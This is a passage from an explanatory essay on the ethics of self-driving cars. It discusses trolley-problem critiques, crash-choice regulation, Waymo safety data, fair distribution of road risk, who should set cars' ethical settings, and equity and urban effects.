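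In an invented example, a fleet trained only on ordinary driving has 100 unavoidable crashes a year, with an average of two deaths in each. Training on crashes lowers the average to 1.5 deaths, but the cars drive less well and have 150 crashes, so deaths rise from 200 to 225. The extra training would save lives only if there were 133 crashes or fewer.

Both programmers may have learned from a trolley case that they should save as many lives as possible. If the first programmer is right about the training, following that principle could produce a car that occasionally hits five people instead of one. Basl and Behrends therefore think that trolley cases can help test principles, but that the principles apply to the design of the whole system and not to a crash that resembles the trolley case.

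Berkey discussed this with Basl and Behrends and replies that the values that should guide direct programming should also, as far as possible, guide the training. They also want values to guide the training, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Basl and Behrends disagree with anyone who would copy the answer to a trolley case directly into a car. How much their argument matters in practice depends on whether training for crashes makes ordinary driving worse, for which they give no measurements, and on how much of the car's software is learned. They say that machine learning is at least central to detecting objects. But if engineers write the rules for steering and braking by hand, they can add a rule for emergencies without retraining everything else.

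### Jenkins on everyday risk

Very few philosophers now accept the trolley problem as a perfect analogy for driverless cars, according to the description of the 2022 book on a Czech Academy of Sciences website. An imperfect analogy can still be useful, and Jenkins has continued to treat crash choices as real design questions. In his 2016 essay, he asks what manufacturers should program, and the Data-Theories Method he helped develop uses crash data where a trolley case would state the outcome.

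Jenkins has also pointed out that driving distributes risk even when nobody crashes. "When you drive down the street, you're putting everyone around you at risk," he told Business Insider, in a remark that the blog Ethics Alarms quoted in January 2017. He explained that drivers leave cyclists and joggers extra space even when they are confident they won't crash, because a cyclist might fall or the driver might have to swerve. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, added that a car could guarantee a pedestrian's safety only by slowing to a crawl whenever someone was walking nearby.

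Manufacturers do make decisions of this kind. Waymo (2016) described programming its cars to slow down or move over when they detect a parked car's open door near a cyclist, so the cyclist has room to avoid it. Waymo (2021) described giving cyclists more room when possible. Ethics Alarms mentions a 2014 Google patent in which a car moves away from a truck in one lane and closer to a smaller car in another. This may be safer for the car's passengers, but it puts the people in the smaller car at slightly greater risk.

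Because these examples happen on ordinary journeys, they support Jenkins's claim better than any rare dilemma could. They also support Himmelreich's view that ordinary traffic deserves more study. Shipman (2025) describes a study by Michael Pflanzer and colleagues that used everyday, low-stakes traffic scenes instead of life-and-death dilemmas. The study applied a model that, as Gibea and Uszkai explain, includes a person's character and intentions, the action itself and its consequences.

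### Company reports and drivers' duties

Martinho and colleagues looked for trolley cases in industry publications. They found suitable reports from 29 of the 66 companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California in June 2020, and searched 86 documents by hand and with text-mining software. None of these documents described a trolley case as philosophers do. The researchers also reviewed 238 academic articles, more than half of which mentioned the trolley problem.

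Several companies accepted that crashes would still happen and discussed rare, dangerous situations. They proposed simulation, better sensors and lower speeds where something blocks the car's view. The delivery company Nuro came closest to describing a dilemma when it wrote that its vehicle could put people's safety before its own contents in an unavoidable collision. That choice is easy because the vehicle carries groceries and no passengers.

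The study shows that companies preferred to present crashes as an engineering problem. It can't show what their software does, because it relies on reports that companies write for investors, customers and regulators. The companies may also have had legal reasons for saying little. Martinho and colleagues found that companies seemed to favour designs with the lowest risk of liability, and a published rule about whom to hit would be awkward to defend in court.

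The engineer Chris Gerdes, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), thought it fair for manufacturers to say that they do not program trolley problems, but also fair to ask what their cars would do in one. Working with Ford, he looked for the answer in traffic law, court decisions and jury instructions. Drivers already owe other road users a duty of care, and they may break a traffic rule if necessary to avoid a collision. For example, a self-driving car could cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if there was no oncoming traffic.

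If someone runs a red light in front of the car, Gerdes wants the car to do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person without endangering anyone else. He does not want it to swerve into a driver who is obeying the law, even if that might cause less harm. Engineers can turn much of this into requirements, such as a safe following distance and a reasonable speed. Ford was using the work to develop some of these requirements.

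Gerdes presents this as a solution to the car's trolley problem, and it gives outsiders roughly the same protection as Hübner and White's proposal. But it is still a moral position that needs defending. In Kauppinen's case of the lost marathon runners, who reasonably believe the road is closed, Gerdes's rule would keep the car away from the lone pedestrian even though three innocent people are in the car's path. The rule also doesn't settle every case. Gerdes mentions mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes, where it may be that nobody has broken a duty to the car. He also relies on existing law more than Jenkins does, since Jenkins thought the law might need to change if it prevented cars from reducing harm.

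### Regulation and practical judgement

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's 2025 book on regulating dilemmas responds to the political objection. They propose comparing public preferences with established moral theories, and using human rights to decide when the result is unclear. For example, both the public and the theories are divided on whether to spare the young, so they would apply the right to equal treatment and have the car ignore age.

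Hölzer (2025) reviews the book from an engineer's point of view in *Enter Technico*. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral student. He points out that present systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. He also questions a survey result that the book takes from a study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, which let people choose to treat both groups equally. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment, but Hölzer found that the study's supplementary data appear to give these figures the other way round. If he is right, the book loses much of its evidence that the public wants cars to save the larger group. In the same study, 53.1% still preferred to spare people who obeyed the rules, which modestly supports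 Jenkins's discount for lawbreaking.

Hölzer also describes rules that already apply. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which need a person ready to take over. It lets a car swerve to avoid a collision only under three conditions:

1. Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
2. It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
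3. It does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Under the second condition, a car may not swerve into one person to save five, so the regulation already settles a version of the bystander's question for these systems. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is less specific. It requires a system to avoid and reduce harm, puts human life first and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. It might allow Jenkins's discount, since breaking the law is an act and not obviously a personal characteristic.

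Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default until they can predict the results of swerving well enough. This is sensible on engineering grounds, because swerving involves other road users whose reactions the car cannot predict. Morally, braking leaves the danger with whoever is already in front of the car, even if that is five people. Better prediction would weaken the engineering argument for braking but would not by itself change the law.

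Gibea and Uszkai are more interested in ordinary traffic, where drivers flash their headlights to let someone in or use their hazard lights to say thank you. They want cars to have a working version of *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for the practical wisdom to decide, from experience, what suits the situation. Some engineers already train cars to imitate human drivers, but Gibea and Uszkai think this method lacks an ethical framework.

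Gibea and Uszkai's proposal describes a skill that cars need and that no list of trolley verdicts would provide. But it is harder to reconcile with the law. Experienced drivers sometimes bend the rules, and Gibea and Uszkai focus on a future in which cars can interpret and even bend them too. Gerdes allows a car to break a traffic law only to avoid a collision. A car that learned from drivers in a city where most people speed would probably speed too, and Gerdes sees no legal basis for that.

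## Questions beyond the crash: release, risk, fairness and cities

Jenkins and his co-editors, David Černý and Tomáš Hříbek, wanted their 2022 book to cover more than crashes. In 2018 they published a call for contributors through the Institute of State and Law in Prague, where Černý works. They wrote that manufacturers and engineers had rarely taken the trolley problem seriously, and that more concrete questions needed attention. For example, navigation software might send traffic through poor neighbourhoods, and cheap driverless rides might weaken support for public transport. Fewer road deaths would also mean fewer donated organs, which many rural hospitals depend on for income.

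The book has 26 newly commissioned chapters, according to the Karel Čapek Center, a research centre in Prague to which all three editors belong. Its four parts cover trolley problems, other ethical issues, political philosophy and the city. The editors originally suggested opening with algorithms "beyond" the trolley problem, but the published book begins with eight chapters on trolley problems.

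Jenkins introduces the second part in *Ethical Issues beyond the Trolley Problem* (2022), where he writes that the editors were frustrated with philosophers' preoccupation with "trolleyology". He still considers trolley problems valuable for testing moral commitments, but thinks they have overshadowed the everyday issues that self-driving cars will raise. For instance, he asks what society owes to workers who lose their jobs, and who should decide how to distribute risk while self-driving cars share the road with human drivers.

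### When to release the cars

Jenkins had already argued for self-driving cars in his 2016 paper for New America. Car accidents killed 30,000 to 35,000 people a year in the United States, and he attributed around 94% of crashes to driver error. A self-driving car does not get sleepy, distracted or angry. But Jenkins did not expect the cars to be perfect, because manufacturers cannot predict every situation on the road and so cannot test for all of them. He cited the failure of Tesla's Autopilot in May 2016 as a warning, although the car was not strictly an autonomous vehicle because Autopilot needed a driver to supervise it.

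The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Investigators recorded the last failure in the chain of events before each crash, and the agency warned that this was not the same as the cause. If a tired driver missed a badly placed stop sign, investigators would probably record the driver's error, though a better sign might have prevented the crash. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board, objected that the figure relieves everyone except drivers of responsibility for safety. The figure also doesn't account for new mistakes that software might make.

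Crash records are better evidence, and there are now enough of them to be useful. Most come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* summarises a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56 million driverless miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows the number of crashes of each type per million miles.

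| Result of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the same kinds of road. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It also raises the human injury-crash rate, because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

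Waymo does this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reported that some safety advocates called the data incomplete when the total stood at 170 million miles. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also says that it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. Still, the differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they are strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people on these streets than human drivers would, though this evidence does not extend to other companies' cars.

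### Is it enough to beat human drivers?

Jenkins asked in 2016 whether a self-driving car only has to be better than a human driver. He worried about victims who would otherwise have been safe, and that worry remains even as the cars improve. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. The people hurt in those three crashes might have been unharmed if humans had been driving.

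One answer is that nobody knows beforehand who will be hit. A pedestrian in Phoenix is less likely to be seriously injured if the cars around her are safer, so she has good reason to accept them even though one could still injure her. This answer is weaker for someone whose own risk goes up. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a careful driver might be less safe in a self-driving car that was only slightly better than that average.

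Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Those newer vehicles have better safety features and fewer claims than the average vehicle, so comparing against them is a stricter test. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter still, but nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive.

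By 2022 Jenkins was also asking when the expected benefits become compelling enough to oblige society to introduce the cars on a large scale. *How Soon Is Now?* (Kahn, 2022) discusses the timing and conditions of widespread use. Such an obligation needs a stronger argument than permission does. A city might reasonably let a company run a few hundred taxis on the evidence that they are probably safer, but replacing most human driving would affect people's jobs and how they get around, and would be hard to reverse.

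Delaying the release of driverless cars also has a downside. "Every day that goes by without driverless cars, people die," the psychologist Azim Shariff told the UCI School of Social Ecology (2017). Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled early and late release and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But Shariff also worried that heavy media coverage of crashes could put off customers and lead to suffocating regulation.

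Suppose self-driving cars could take over the tenth of American driving that accounts for 3,000 of the country's 30,000 road deaths a year. Cars that were 10% safer than human drivers would save 300 lives a year, or 1,500 over five years. If manufacturers instead spent those five years developing cars that were 90% safer, the new cars would then save 2,700 lives a year. Early release looks better because it saves an extra 1,500 lives. But if it provoked a backlash that kept the better cars off the road for seven months, that gain would disappear.

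The case for early release therefore depends on public trust as well as crash rates. Waymo's cars seem closer to the 90% version on city streets, so there is little safety reason to hold them back there. A company whose cars are barely safer than human drivers would have a much weaker case, because one badly handled death could set back other companies too.

### What carmakers owe other road users

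Even a car that makes roads safer overall can distribute the remaining risk unfairly. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that designers cannot avoid this issue with a simple rule such as braking.

Berkey considers this problem in hybrid traffic, where self-driving and human-driven vehicles share the road. In a case he calls Country Road, a small car with a human driver and one passenger has stopped across both lanes after avoiding an animal. A self-driving sports utility vehicle (SUV) with one occupant can't stop in time, and a truck with a human driver is coming the other way. The SUV has three options:

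- **Stay in its lane.** The small car's passenger will almost certainly die, and the SUV's occupant will probably have a minor injury.
- **Hit a concrete wall.** The SUV's occupant has a 30% risk of serious injury and a 2% risk of death. Nobody else gets hurt.
- **Cross in front of the truck.** The SUV's occupant has a 90% chance of escaping any injury. But there is a 70% chance that the truck hits the small car, and if it does, a 90% chance that both people in that car die.

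The expected number of deaths is about 1 if the SUV stays in its lane, 0.02 if it hits the wall and 1.26 if it crosses in front of the truck. Crossing is the safest option for the SUV's occupant but the deadliest overall. The SUV might also be left untouched, in which case Waymo's comparison would miss the crash, because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. Police data on human drivers also leave out such crashes, so the comparison would be biased only if self-driving cars caused them more often than people do.

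Berkey expects self-driving cars to belong mainly to wealthy people at first. If the cars always put their occupants first, richer people would become safer partly by putting more risk on those who can't afford one. He instead proposes a principle of Fair Risk Distribution, under which carmakers should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless they have a morally compelling reason not to. He counts reducing the total number of injuries and deaths as such a reason and gives it priority over equality.

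Berkey thinks the two aims seldom conflict, because people do not know which side of a future crash they will be on. A rule that minimises harm therefore gives most of them roughly the same risk. He mentions an exception for someone who regularly drives a road in only one direction, if the least harmful manoeuvre on that road usually endangers people going that way.

Pedestrians and cyclists may deserve more than an equal share of protection. Someone who chooses to ride in a car puts others at considerable risk, whereas a pedestrian endangers hardly anyone. Berkey therefore thinks it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian, even if that is the only way to save several occupants. If everybody could afford a self-driving car, he would also accept favouring people who buy one, since they make the roads safer for everyone, while people who kept driving themselves would be choosing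 to impose extra risk.

Carmakers already sell large SUVs that protect their occupants and endanger people in smaller cars, and few people think this is wrong. Berkey argues that this practice should trouble us more than it does. He compares it to letting wealth determine who gets medical care, an example he credits to Jenkins.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody could complain about self-driving cars that favoured their occupants, because even these cars would make everyone safer. Berkey agrees that they would be better than no self-driving cars. But he thinks carmakers could sell fairer ones by explaining how much safer they are than ordinary cars. Jenkins was less optimistic in 2016 that people would buy them. If Berkey is wrong about what people will buy, his own argument supports the less fair cars.

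Waymo's airbag figures give a rough idea of who has benefited so far. Subtracting the last row of the table from the row above it leaves crashes in which an airbag inflated only in another vehicle. Waymo's rate for these is 0.24 per million miles, about 56% lower than the human rate of 0.55. People in other vehicles have therefore benefited, but less than people in Waymo's cars, for whom the rate is 95% lower. This doesn't show that Waymo favours its passengers, because when a driver runs into the back of a taxi, an airbag is more likely to inflate in the vehicle behind, and Waymo has reduced rear-end crashes less than most other types.

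### Who should choose the settings?

Berkey argues that every carmaker has a duty not to be the first to sell a car that systematically favours its occupants. Once one company does, he thinks the others are probably free to follow, since most buyers would choose such a car and a company that held back would change nothing. But a company has a strong incentive to break the duty first if it expects a rival to do so soon, so Berkey thinks the law should ideally forbid these cars.

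In *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, Formosa (2022) asks who should make this kind of decision. The obvious candidates are the user, the manufacturer and the government. In a 2014 survey, 44% of respondents wanted to choose how their car would behave in an emergency, 33% preferred to leave it to lawmakers and 12% to the carmaker. Later surveys in Britain and Japan found that people were less willing to buy a car if someone else had fixed its ethical setting.

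Personal choice might therefore save lives by getting more people into safer cars. But it would also let each buyer favour the car's occupants, which Berkey thinks no manufacturer should be the first to do, and the people put at greater risk would have no say. Kauppinen's exception for users who want to take on more risk avoids that unfairness but probably wouldn't attract many buyers. A legal limit on favouring occupants, with some choice within it, seems the best way to combine saving lives with fairness. It would also keep responsible manufacturers from losing customers to selfish ones.

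Human drivers can shift risk as well. In their call for contributors, the editors ask how to stop people from playing "chicken" with cars they know will swerve, and note that this had already happened. A setting that protects everyone equally could encourage more of this behavior, which is a reason to pair any such setting with penalties for drivers who exploit it.

### Who gains and who pays

In his video for Wireless Philosophy, Jenkins asks whether people can enjoy the benefits of self-driving cars fairly, without pushing the burdens onto the less fortunate. Safety is only part of this question. A passenger might get a cheaper ride while a taxi driver loses a job, and the passenger's gain does nothing to compensate the driver. Jenkins therefore asks in his introduction what society should do for displaced workers.

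Anne Brown's chapter is titled "Can Autonomous Cars Deliver Equity?", and the answer depends largely on who can get a ride. The cars now operate largely as taxis, so people no longer have to buy one to use it, which weakens Berkey's assumption about wealth. He anticipated this but expected that relying on such rides for every journey would for some time cost more than running an ordinary car. People who never pay for a ride can still benefit. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

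In their research review, *Equity issues associated with the widespread implementation of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Fatima, Hsiu Lee and Dannenberg identify nine areas in which self-driving cars could affect equity and conclude that policy could either reduce or worsen social inequities. Jeffrey Chan and Jiwon Shim, in *The Autonomous Vehicle in Asian Cities* (2022), add that inequality is not always about money. They use short scenes of city life to discuss prejudice against women in Seoul and relations between city dwellers in Singapore, and argue that paying attention to such social issues can also improve public safety.

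In cities, the hope that self-driving cars will give more people independence conflicts with the hope for clearer streets and cleaner air. Jason Borenstein, John Bucher and Joseph Herkert explain in *Ethics, Autonomous Vehicles, and the Future City* (2022) that the cars could help people who cannot drive, but that more people travelling alone by car may mean more congestion and air pollution. A blind person would gain a great deal from such a car, but the streets would fill up if thousands of commuters also left the bus for one.

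If self-driving cars replaced all human driving and kept Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, traffic would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel out the safety benefit. But a driverless trip that replaces a bus ride adds a car to the road, and cities would become noticeably more congested long before traffic had grown that much.

Hříbek is more hopeful. He told the Czech Academy of Sciences that philosophers since Plato had stressed the political and human importance of the traditional pedestrian city, which cars destroyed or at least disrupted in the last century. He argues that self-driving cars could partly restore it. Shared taxis might do this by freeing space that parked cars now occupy, but only if the city gives that space to pedestrians instead of adding traffic lanes.
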